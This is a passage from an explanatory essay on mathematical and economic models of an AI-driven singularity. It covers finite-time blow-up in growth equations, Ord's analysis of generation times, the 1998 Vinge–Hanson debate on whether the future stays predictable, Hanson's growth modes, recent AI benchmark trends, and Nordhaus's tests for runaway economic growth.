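After n doublings, 4/2ⁿ years remain, so infinitely many doublings fit into the four years. At the end of each doubling, the speed is 4/(4 − t) times the original, where t is the number of years elapsed. This formula solves the growth equation with r = 2 and k = ¼.

Almost all of the growth comes at the end. After three years, computers are only four times as fast as at the start. They become a thousand times as fast about a day and a half before the four years are up, and a million times as fast about two minutes before. The next doubling would have to take one minute, including the time to design and manufacture the new chips.

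The original model, which Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out in two equations, also includes money:

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, with the human community set at 1. R is the rate of spending on AI, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. The first equation expresses that money buys artificial scientists, and the second that scientists make computing cheaper. The constant a is 0.1733, so that a community of size 1 halves the cost of computing every four years. Combining the two equations gives

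dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

As c grows, the c² term dominates, so the growth exponent is effectively 2. Solomonoff calculated that c becomes infinite after 4.62 years if a year's spending at the original prices buys machines equal to the whole human community (R = 1). With a tenth of the money it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years, less than five times as long as with the full budget.

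Solomonoff did not believe that progress would actually become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations stop being valid as one approaches them. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, because past drops in cost had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. For the 11-year case, he considered it very likely that the scientific community would grow by a factor of at least 100.

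He also expected very intelligent machines, with better models and more computing power, to give people "much better predictions than ever before", although some obstacles would remain, such as public predictions that change the behaviour they predict. Vinge later drew the opposite conclusion about forecasting from the same expectation that machines would surpass people. The growth equation supports neither conclusion, because it describes how fast ability grows, not how well anyone can predict.

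The roboticist Hans Moravec found that machines could reach infinite speed in a finite time without doubling in speed each generation. As Ord recounts, it is enough if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first. If the first generation takes two years, later ones take 2/4, 2/9 and 2/16 of a year, and infinitely many of them fit into about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the later times are 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 and so on. These add up to more than any finite number of years, so the machines never reach infinite speed.

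### How economists get an exponent above 1

Economists first found exponents above 1 in the history of population. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) combined two assumptions. The first is that ideas are *nonrival*, so any number of people can use an idea without using it up. A larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone benefits from what they invent. The second assumption, from Malthus, is that technology limits population, because people multiply until they have used up the extra food that better methods provide.

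If the growth rate of technology is proportional to population P, and population keeps pace with technology, then the growth rate of population is also proportional to P. That gives

dP/dt = kP²

and the exponent is 2. More people have more ideas, and more ideas feed more people.

The historical record roughly fits this. According to Kremer's estimates, quoted in DeLong (1998), there were about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 50 million in 1000 BC, 720 million in 1750 and 1.2 billion in 1850. The average doubling time fell from about 2,500 years between 10,000 BC and 1000 BC to about 136 years between 1750 and 1850. But the acceleration was uneven. Population more than tripled in the last thousand years BC, then grew by little more than half in the next thousand.

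Kremer also compared societies that had no possible contact, and found that those with larger initial populations had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison tests whether more people lead to more ideas, which a curve for the whole world can't do by itself. But there are only a handful of such societies in history.

World population stopped following the pattern after the mid-twentieth century. As people became richer, they had fewer children, so more output no longer produced more people.

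AI could restore this link, because anyone with enough money can buy more computers and run more copies of an AI researcher. Ord explains how recent models obtain the result, starting from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, so twice as many researchers achieve less than twice as much. β is positive because ideas become harder to find. If the number of researchers is fixed, A has an exponent of 1 − β, which is below 1, so there is no explosion.

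Now let AI do the research, and let A measure how efficiently it uses computing power. With an amount C of computing power, the AI supplies labour of L = CA, so every gain in efficiency also adds researchers. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent is now r = 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, which means the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With λ = 0.7, for instance, r is 1.3 if β is 0.4, but 0.8 if β is 0.9. Whether AI research would explode in this model therefore depends on two numbers that researchers have to estimate. Ord adds that the model describes a labour explosion, because the AI systems become cheaper to run but not more intelligent. He thinks this makes it something of a lower bound, since an AI could also work on its own intelligence.

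Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, asked what happens if machines take over all the work in a sector. If machines make all goods, output is Y = AK, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of capital, including the machines. If a society invests a fixed share of its output, its capital stock grows faster as A rises. As long as technology improves exponentially, the economy's growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite on every date.

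If machines do all the research instead, the equation for ideas becomes dA/dt = KA^φ, where φ measures how much existing ideas help in finding new ones. Capital grows roughly in step with technology, so the effective exponent is about 1 + φ, and output becomes infinite in finite time if φ is positive. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek follow Aghion and colleagues in calling the first outcome a Type I growth explosion and the second a Type II. Growth is unbounded in both, but only a Type II explosion has a finite-time singularity.

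Both results require machines to do all the work. Aghion and colleagues warn that growth may depend less on what we are good at than on what is essential and hard to improve.

### Faster than any exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, growth faster than exponential always reaches infinity in finite time. Ord showed that this results from using a power of A and isn't true of all faster-than-exponential growth. He replaced kAʳ with an unspecified function f(A) and asked how long A takes to become infinite.

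To rise by a small amount dA, the quantity needs a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times all the way from the starting level gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If f(A) stays positive and the integral is finite, A becomes infinite at t*. Ord calls this the *blow-up condition*. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the integral equals 1, so A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If f(A) = A, the integral is infinite, so A grows exponentially but never becomes infinite in finite time.

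The function A log A lies between these two. If dA/dt = A log A, the logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A grows as the exponential of an exponential. If A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every year, its values in the following years are 100, 10,000, 100 million and so on, with the number of zeros doubling each time. After ten years, A is a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros. The percentage growth rate rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential, but it remains finite at every date.

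A log A could describe a population of AI researchers who learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number. Ord considers this plausible but fragile, since even slight diminishing returns would push growth out of the narrow zone between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Other functions, such as A log A log(log A), also fall in this zone, but raising the last factor of any of them to a power even slightly above 1 makes growth reach infinity in finite time.

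This kind of growth is not physically possible for long, even though it never reaches a mathematical infinity. In the example, A passes 10¹²⁸ after seven years, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If A counted anything made of matter, the equation would have to stop holding well before then, just as one with a finite-time singularity would.

Data also cannot prove that the blow-up condition holds, because the condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity and people can measure only a finite range. Suppose an AI's ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. If that pattern continued, ability after t months would be about e^(0.05t²) times the original, which is finite for every t, although the growth might look like the approach to a singularity. Anyone who claims that progress is unbounded must therefore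 rely on a theory about levels of A that no one has observed.

### Why a loop of fixed length never reaches infinity

The equations so far treat feedback as continuous, as if every improvement immediately helped to produce the next. Real feedback comes in steps. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. When an AI system helps to build its successor, the length of a step, called the *generation time*, may be months or years.

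If Aₙ is the ability of the nth system, the stepwise version of the growth equation is

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the stepwise version gives successive values of 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. In the continuous version, A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If each generation takes one unit, the stepwise version has only reached 2 by then. It then grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite, because a finite number of finite steps has a finite total. The same is true if the generation time varies but never falls below some positive minimum.

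The length of a loop can greatly affect how fast a process grows. Yudkowsky describes the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its multiplication factor was 1.0006, and its intensity doubled every two minutes. The reaction needed the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that fission products release after a delay, and this delay made the average loop much longer. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached the same factor, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

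To become infinite in finite time, a stepwise process must fit infinitely many generations into that time, so each generation must be shorter than the last by enough. If the generations last 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year and so on, more than 12,000 of them fit into ten years, but only finitely many fit into any period. If they last ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into a single year. The gains must also add up without limit. Ord combines the two requirements in a theorem. If Tₙ is the length of the nth generation and ΔAₙ is the gain it brings, A becomes infinite in finite time if and only if

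ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite.

The proof is short. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations are complete by any given date, so A is still finite. If the gains have a finite total, A can't exceed it even after infinitely many generations. If the times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many generations are completed within that time, and A passes every finite level.

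Far exceeding one requirement cannot make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, generation n takes 1/n of a year, and each generation multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it passes 10⁶⁰⁰ after four generations, or about two years, but it never becomes infinite. In another example, generation n takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. This process becomes infinite after about 100.6 years, but one second before that, its total gain is only about 2,190. For almost all of those 100.6 years, the first process is vastly further ahead.

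A quantity's doubling time can keep shrinking without the quantity ever becoming infinite. In the earlier example, where the number of zeros doubled every year, A doubles in an ever smaller fraction of a year. But if each year is one generation, the generation time is constant and A can't become infinite. Speed does become infinite in Solomonoff's example, because the generation time halves with each doubling of speed.

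Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to come arbitrarily close to zero, because each way of improving AI seems to need some minimum time. He therefore now expects a strong feedback loop to produce growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite, a kind of growth that was a curiosity in the continuous equations.

### Who expects a literal infinity

Ord writes that he is not sure whether anyone working in the field believes the modelled quantity will really become infinite. The creators of the models mostly reject the idea. Kendiukhov, like Solomonoff, says that no AI can reach an infinite level in practice, and uses the infinity to date a change of regime. But he also writes that the physical limits are so high that we can ignore them for now, and that the change would make further forecasts impossible. His equation contains no term for forecasting, so the claim about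 forecasts needs a separate argument.

Kurzweil, the person most closely associated with the singularity, rejected the literal version in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. In a passage that Ord quotes, he found it difficult to see how a finite world could produce "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing". He preferred A log A, partly because it avoids the infinity, and thought such growth was already visible in long-run data. Two years later, in *The Singularity is Near*, he predicted that by the middle of this century growth rates would be so steep that they would seem vertical, though still finite. The blog post *singularity as phase transition* (2011) calls it curious that the book's appendix derives formulas for growth with a finite-time singularity, which Kurzweil then promptly dismissed.

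The book's epilogue contains one exception. Kurzweil wrote that if a future civilisation could create and colonise other universes, its intelligence could eventually exceed "any specific finite level". This is strictly a claim of unbounded progress, although it gives no date at which progress would become infinite. Like Tipler's theory, it depends on speculative cosmology, and the growth equations do not support it.

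A few narrow measures of AI ability could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening, but that is a fact about the measures.

### Very fast growth before a limit

The defensible version of the view is that AI could bring a long stretch of very fast growth before growth reaches some limit. Biologists use exponential growth to describe the early spread of a population, although they know it will eventually run short of food or space. Ord argues that a curve with a finite-time singularity, which goes to infinity at a finite date, can likewise be the best simple description of part of the rise. If the limit lies many orders of magnitude above the starting point, the curve might cover most of the rise in ability even if it fits for only a short time.

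In Solomonoff's four-year example, suppose physics stops computers at a thousand times their original speed. They reach this limit about a day and a half before the four years are up. If the limit is a million times the original speed, they reach it about two minutes before. Raising the limit a thousandfold therefore changes the date by less than two days. If the assumptions held until then, a forecaster could predict the date very accurately without knowing how high the limit was.

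Defenders of this version still have to show that AI research would produce strong enough returns, that generation times could shrink far enough, and that the limits are far above present levels. But they can argue that progress could be dangerously fast without showing that r is above 1. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human rate.

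## The view that much of the future stays predictable

Some writers hold that a transformative technology would make only some forecasts unreliable, because a break in one process can leave another untouched. In their view, a forecast still holds if whatever it depends on still holds, such as a law of physics, the aims of whoever is in charge, or a long-run regularity in history. Most of the dispute is about aims and historical regularities, which are less secure than physics.

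### The case against total unpredictability

Bostrom was among the critics of total unpredictability in the 1998 debate that Hanson hosted. He doubted that the future would become unpredictable, even if superintelligence arrived and technology then advanced extremely fast. He called unpredictability a very strong claim because it means that we cannot know anything about the world after the singularity, not just that we currently don't. Anyone who believed this, he argued, would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not anticipate the effects of anything they did now.

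This argument shows what we would lose if the claim were true, but it does not show that the claim is false. It also applies only to the most extreme version of the claim, because steering the future is pointless only if we cannot tell which actions make a good outcome more likely. A cheap safety measure that raised the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 per cent would be worth taking, even though the future would remain almost as uncertain as before.

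Bostrom also gave examples of what we could foresee, such as a superintelligence starting a spherical wave of colonisation that would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This is plausible because more matter and energy would help with almost any goal, so the forecast hardly depends on the machine's particular goal. Astronomers have seen no such wave from another civilisation. Vinge had suggested that alien civilisations might be too strange for us to interact with. Bostrom disagreed, so he needed another explanation, such as that no other civilisation within view is advanced enough to start one.

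Bostrom thought that economic rationality would make some behaviour predictable if several independent agents were competing, but he suspected that there might be only one agent. Yudkowsky, another of the thirteen commenters, questioned whether conflicting goals, limited resources or separate agents would exist at all after the singularity. Without them, economic theory would be of little use for predicting what happens.

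His most ambitious example concerned values. People will build the first superintelligences and can influence what these machines value, and very advanced technology would let the machines reshape the world accordingly. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time. For each value, there is a final state of the world that contains as much as possible of whatever is valued, and events would run along one of a few tracks towards such a state. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis. He admitted that we might not be able to work out which arrangement of matter would best serve a given value, or imagine what living in that world would be like. He also allowed that a serious mistake could give a machine values that nobody intended. This exception matters a great deal because mistakes may be able to produce far more values than influential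 people hold.

The physicist Michael Nielsen wrote that a useful prediction need not be certain, as long as it does not give every possible future the same probability. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence strongly favoured him. Forecasters can at least rule some things out. Relativity gives us strong reason to think that nobody will ever send a signal faster than light, and physicists showed in 1982 that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Both limits would apply to a superhuman machine as much as they apply to us. But Nielsen was not sure how much anyone could say about future social, political and economic institutions, which are hard to forecast even now.

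### A fog instead of a wall

Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson objected that understanding does not follow a simple ranking of intelligence. Goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. He argued that once a mind can reason abstractly, its understanding of other minds depends mainly on how much it knows about minds in general. Groups of people also already manage systems too complex for any one of them. Hanson saw our vision fading "into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at Vinge's opaque wall.

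If the limit on forecasting were like a wall, forecasts of every kind would become worthless at about the same date, whereas if it were like a fog, errors would grow the further ahead one forecasts, and faster for some quantities than for others.

The debate continued for two weeks on an email list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Hal Finney took up a similar analogy, in which we are to superhuman minds as insects are to us, and pointed out that insects do predict some human behaviour. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and lice and cockroaches live successfully alongside us. Their instincts act as a rough model of people, accurate enough for the few things that matter to them. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict some of what superhuman minds do without understanding their thoughts.

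The analogy has a weakness. Natural selection shaped those instincts over many generations of contact with large animals. Such instincts can fail when something new appears, as when a moth circles an electric lamp all night. We would have had no earlier contact with superhuman machines when the first ones arrived.

Vinge conceded a good deal in his reply. He thought the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was that it suggested something becoming infinite. He defended the weak reading of his claim, that progress would become less knowable, as "still very credible". He kept the strong reading only as an intuition, and admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson.

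He had been moving towards Hanson's view for five or ten years. He could now imagine a superhuman whose conscious, deciding self was not much deeper than a person's, but which drew on vast unconscious processing. It would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. He also accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that no technology could reach. On steering the transition, he wrote that if it were slow, speculating about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death".

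Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. Nine days later, Hanson gave up trying to make the idea precise. Finney and colleagues record his complaint that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans. The complaint is fair, because Vinge had made his claim easier to defend without saying how much less understandable progress would become or how anyone would measure it.

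### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky later described a kind of forecast that works even when the forecaster is less intelligent than the person whose actions are being forecast. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he imagines watching Garry Kasparov, then the world's best-known chess player, play an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so his best guess at the next move would be the same for either of them. He still expects the game to end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won.

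His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Before he gets into the car, he can predict that they will reach the airport, though he cannot predict the turn at any junction. He must know that his friend wants to get him there, can plan a route and knows the city well enough, but he does not need to know where the journey starts.

Chess ratings make it possible to calculate how good such a forecast is. In the *Elo system*, a player's rating rises and falls with results, and the difference D between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½:

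E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If D is 400, then E = 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. This is an average score, not the probability of a win. For example, a player who won 84 of 100 games, drew 14 and lost 2 would average 0.91.

Even a spectator who could guess each of the stronger player's moves correctly half the time would have about a one in a trillion chance of guessing 40 in a row. The result would be far easier to predict than the moves leading to it.

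The result of a game is easier to predict when the gap in ability between the players is larger. Under the Elo rating system, the stronger player's expected score is 0.64 with a lead of 100 points, 0.76 with 200 and 0.99 with 800. But as that player improves, a spectator whose own ability stays the same will probably find the moves harder to guess. So we may be able to predict what a mind much better than our own will achieve, even if we cannot simulate it.

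But totals can be predictable without any goal. *SEQ RERUN Belief in Intelligence*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, raises the case of a fair coin, which lands heads close to half the time in a long series. The driver differs from the coin by responding to disturbances, such as by finding another way to the airport when a road is closed. If the first hundred tosses all come up heads, later tosses are no more likely to come up tails.

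A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Belief in Intelligence* makes a similar contrast with a pinball machine. Someone who knows the odds of every bounce can prove that the ball will reach the bottom, but the commenter argues that predicting Kasparov's game requires knowing that he is trying to win. In principle, a complete list of the odds of every move by both players in every position would also be enough, but nobody could compile one, and knowing the players' strengths and goals makes it unnecessary.

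The method therefore fails if we do not know the goal. Suppose there is an even chance that the stronger player has taken a bribe and will lose on purpose. The expected score falls from 0.91 to about 0.45, and the 400-point advantage is almost no help in predicting who will win. Similarly, we might be sure of superhuman machines' ability and still be unable to predict what they would bring about. Bostrom's track hypothesis has the same weakness, since it depends on a reliable list of the goals the machines might have.

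Chess is also an unusually easy case because its rules define success and allow only three results. If we know a machine's goal, we may be able to predict that it will reach the goal but not what else it will change in the process, and those side effects might matter more to us than the goal. Similarly, a passenger can know that the driver will reach the airport without knowing whether the driver will break the speed limit on the way.

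### Hanson's forecast of the next growth mode

A forecast can also rely on a pattern in past breaks. Hanson (1998) looked for such a pattern in two million years of economic history in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. In his interpretation, the economy normally grows at a steady exponential rate. Some activities grow faster, but they almost always slow down as the size of the whole economy limits them. Very rarely, one of them transforms the economy so thoroughly that the rest of the economy speeds up to match it.

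He used 54 estimates of total world output. Most came from the economist Brad DeLong, who had inferred early output from estimates of population, because income per person stayed roughly constant for most of history. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer estimates based on genetic evidence. In the revision of May 2000, he combined successive exponential curves x and y with the formula

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

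If a is 1, the formula adds the two curves. A larger a makes the change from one mode to the next more sudden, and a smaller positive a makes it more gradual. The best fit had three modes.

| Mode | Doubling time of world output | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
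| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

The first speed-up compares hunting with the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. The average error of this model was 1.7 per cent. Hanson also fitted a curve with a finite-time singularity to the same data. That curve had an average error of 10 per cent and became infinite in 2004.

If the next mode speeds growth up by one of the same three factors, world output will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. If such a mode first had a noticeable effect in 2041 and hit no limits, the economy would grow by a larger factor by 2047 than it had in the previous two million years. But Hanson thought growth would very likely reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades. His forecast therefore extends across a break and assumes bounded growth.

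The model passes some rough tests. A forecaster in the farming era, when output doubled every 909 years, could have applied either of the two earlier speed-ups and predicted a doubling time of about 6 or 3.7 years for the next mode. World output has since doubled about every 15 years. Growth sped up about sixtyfold, and the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of between two and four. But the forecaster would have needed estimates of prehistoric growth that nobody had then.

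Hanson also refitted the model using only data up to 1900. The new fit gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but dated industry's dominance to 2060 instead of 2020. As a result, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold during the twentieth century, but output actually grew 37-fold. A simpler model that added four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth. Hanson concluded that estimates of timing seem less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

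The model fits more recent growth less well. When one mode overtakes another, the formula puts the growth rate halfway between their rates, which gives about 5.5 per cent a year in 2020. The world economy has grown by roughly 3 per cent a year since 2000.

The forecast's greatest weakness is that it rests on only three speed-ups, two of which are between economic modes. If the logarithms of those two come from a single normal distribution, a standard 95 per cent prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from about 50 minutes to 12 years, which includes a possible slowdown. If the growth of animal brains counts as a third case, the interval narrows to between three days and eight weeks. The forecast is therefore informative only if brain size belongs in the same series as economic output. Neither interval allows for errors in the early data, which Hanson calls "pretty poor" in a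 blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*.

The forecast also changed with the model. In June 1998, Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* gave a doubling time of one month to four years. The simpler model with four exponentials gives about two and a half weeks to four years. For the date of the next transition, different assumptions within the preferred model give 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120, and also 1976 and 1996, which had already passed. By December 2000, the abstract of the revised paper, Hanson (2000), claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days instead of years, which is about as much as the evidence can support. Even so, the model yields a number that can be checked against later data, and it does so without predicting what superhuman agents will want or invent.

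### Evidence from recent AI progress

AI has not yet produced the break that Vinge described, but its progress partly tests which quantities remain predictable while a technology changes quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or tests of AI systems, into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score on the index has risen in a nearly straight line by 14 points a year.

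Individual releases stay close to that trend. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024. Over the following seven months, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 set new records, and their scores all fall within 2.4 points of a line that starts at o1-mini's score and rises by 14 points a year. At that pace, 2.4 points is about two months of progress. Some of the difference is probably measurement error, since the 90 per cent interval for o1-mini's score is five points wide.

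Forecasts of particular benchmarks have been less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert it surveyed is substantially underestimating progress.

Part of the reason may be arithmetic. A benchmark score cannot go below 0 or above 100 per cent, and it often rises steeply in between. Suppose the score on some test climbs from 10 to 90 per cent in a year, while the index rises by 14 points. A forecaster who expects this climb to start six months too late will predict 10 per cent when the true score is 50. The same delay would cause an error of only 7 points on the index. Averaging also reduces error. If errors on 37 benchmarks were independent, the error in their average would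 be about six times smaller than the error in a typical one.

But the errors are not independent, because a new training method can raise many scores at once, as happened with reasoning models. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Extending that rate from September 2024 would have predicted a gain of 12 points over two years, while the trend for reasoning models gave 28. The aggregate index also had a structural break, after which it became regular again at a faster pace.

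The comparison with expert forecasts is also not quite fair, because Epoch AI drew its line through scores it already had, whereas the experts had to commit to their forecasts beforehand. A fairer test would fix the line on a given date and compare it only with later models. Whether a trend looks straight also depends on the scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses another measure from the research organisation METR, the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of this length because that makes progress approximately linear. Plotted in hours, the same progress would be a curve that keeps getting steeper.

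A forecaster who knows next year's score on the index still does not know which tasks the new systems will be able to do, or what people will use them for. Someone choosing a career or writing a safety rule may need forecasts of those things rather than of the score.

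## The view that progress slows as it meets limits

People who say that AI will run into limits may mean only that limits exist, or that those limits are close to present or human ability. Nearly all sides accept that limits exist. Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity his own equations produced, and even Yudkowsky's strong version of the intelligence explosion stops at physical limits. People disagree about how close the limits are.

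Much of the evidence for a nearby ceiling shows only that progress gets harder. Diminishing returns affect how far AI advances in a given century but, as the growth equation showed, they need not stop progress.

### Easy improvements come first

Hanson argued in the 1998 debate that growth in intelligence could slow if each improvement is harder to make than the last. People who expect a runaway, he wrote, often imagine an engineer that redesigns itself to be 1 per cent smarter, and they assume that each further 1 per cent is equally hard. On that assumption, if the first gain takes a year, the engineer finishes each later gain slightly sooner, and infinitely many gains fit into 101 years. But if each gain is 1 per cent harder than the last, the two effects cancel, every gain takes a year, and intelligence grows by 1 per cent a year. If each gain is 2 per cent harder, growth slows.

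Hanson thought that tasks get harder because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, so later years of schooling add less. Average IQ scores rose at a steady rate through the twentieth century. Computers made engineers far more capable for decades, yet chips did not improve any faster. The chip example is the most relevant because better chips helped engineers design the next ones, whereas people with higher IQ scores had no comparable way to raise the scores of the next generation.

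Economists later measured how quickly research gets harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity for chips falls by 7 per cent a year (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2020). For the American economy as a whole, it falls by about 5 per cent a year, halving every 13 years (quoted in Warsh, *The great productivity stagnation*).

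The essay *Draft for comment* replies that progress need not stagnate just because new ideas get harder to find. Chip density kept doubling because the industry kept hiring more researchers. A country cannot double its number of researchers every 13 years forever, but AI could add researchers much faster than that.

The same figures give a rough test of whether this would be enough. In Jones's equation, described earlier, λ measures how much extra researchers help and β how fast ideas get harder to find. If machines do all the research, growth explodes when β is smaller than λ. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate:

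growth rate of A = δL^λ A^(−β)

This rate stays constant only if the extra researchers exactly offset the extra difficulty, so

β/λ = (growth rate of researchers) / (growth rate of A)

For chips, research effort grew by about 7 per cent a year while density grew by about 35 per cent, doubling every two years. The ratio of effort growth to density growth is 0.2, far below the threshold of 1. For the whole economy, effort had to grow by about 5 per cent a year to sustain productivity growth of 1 or 2 per cent, so the ratio is between about 2.5 and 5. On these numbers, automated research would produce an explosion in chip design but not in the whole economy, although ideas are getting harder to find in both.

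The calculation is crude because it assumes that denser chips supply proportionally more artificial researchers and that factories and experiments never delay them. But it shows that falling research productivity is not enough to determine whether progress will slow, because that depends on how much progress each extra unit of effort still produces.

### Signs of acceleration in the economy

If AI were about to cause runaway economic growth, some economic statistics should already be changing. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for such changes in American data. He argued that the outcome depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily producers or consumers replace one thing with another as relative prices change. When it is above 1, they switch so readily to whatever is getting cheaper that they spend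 a larger share of their money on it.

Computing keeps getting cheaper, and the effect on growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour. If it is above 1, computing makes up a growing share of the inputs to production, and the economy increasingly consists of machines that produce machines. In his model the growth rate then rises without limit. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year, growth exceeds the range of the chart after about 70 years. If the elasticity is below 1, cheap computing eventually stops mattering, because the economy still needs labour, energy and materials that computing cannot replace.

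Nordhaus used "Singularity" for growth above 20 per cent a year. Even in his model output never becomes infinite on any date.

His test of consumer demand was negative. He compared prices and spending across 89 categories of consumption from 1929 to 2012, and found that people spent a slightly shrinking share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest. This reduced growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He then ran six tests on production.

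| Sign of approaching runaway growth | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, and impossible to distinguish from it reliably | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, and 1.0 per cent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | A rise of nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
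| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | A slowly falling ratio since 1960, lately almost constant | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | A rise, mostly in intellectual property such as software | Positive |
| Fast productivity growth outside information technology, caused by unmeasured improvements in computing | No broad rise up to 2014 | Negative |

Two of the six tests were positive, and he called both weak. Extrapolating from them, he estimated that the takeoff was about a century away or more. If capital's share of income kept rising at its recent pace, it would reach 80 per cent around 2100. In his simulation, growth became explosive at that level.

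The best reply is that this extrapolation assumes a constant pace of change, which is the point in dispute. In a model like his, with an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share rises as the fifth root of effective capital per worker. For capital's share to go from 40 to 80 per cent, that ratio must rise sixfold, so effective capital per worker must grow by a factor of 6⁵, or about 7,800. That takes 94 years at 10 per cent a year but only 22 years at 50 per cent. If AI raised that growth rate, extrapolating the old trend would give a date that is far too late. The tests can show that a takeoff had not begun by about 2014, but they give much weaker evidence about what happens if machines start to do research.

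Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that American productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. He attributes this to a "harvest phase" after years of investment. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that firms may instead have been shedding surplus hours left over from the last downturn, which raises output per hour without any new technology. Capital input also grew more slowly than before, which CSIS considers hard to reconcile with a technological boom. One good year would be weak evidence in any case, and 2.7 per cent is far below Nordhaus's threshold of 20 per cent.

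The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows Nordhaus's six indicators over time. It sets rules for what counts as evidence of a takeoff, and warns that such evidence would be consistent with explosive growth but would not prove that it is coming.

### Whether self-improvement could continue for long enough

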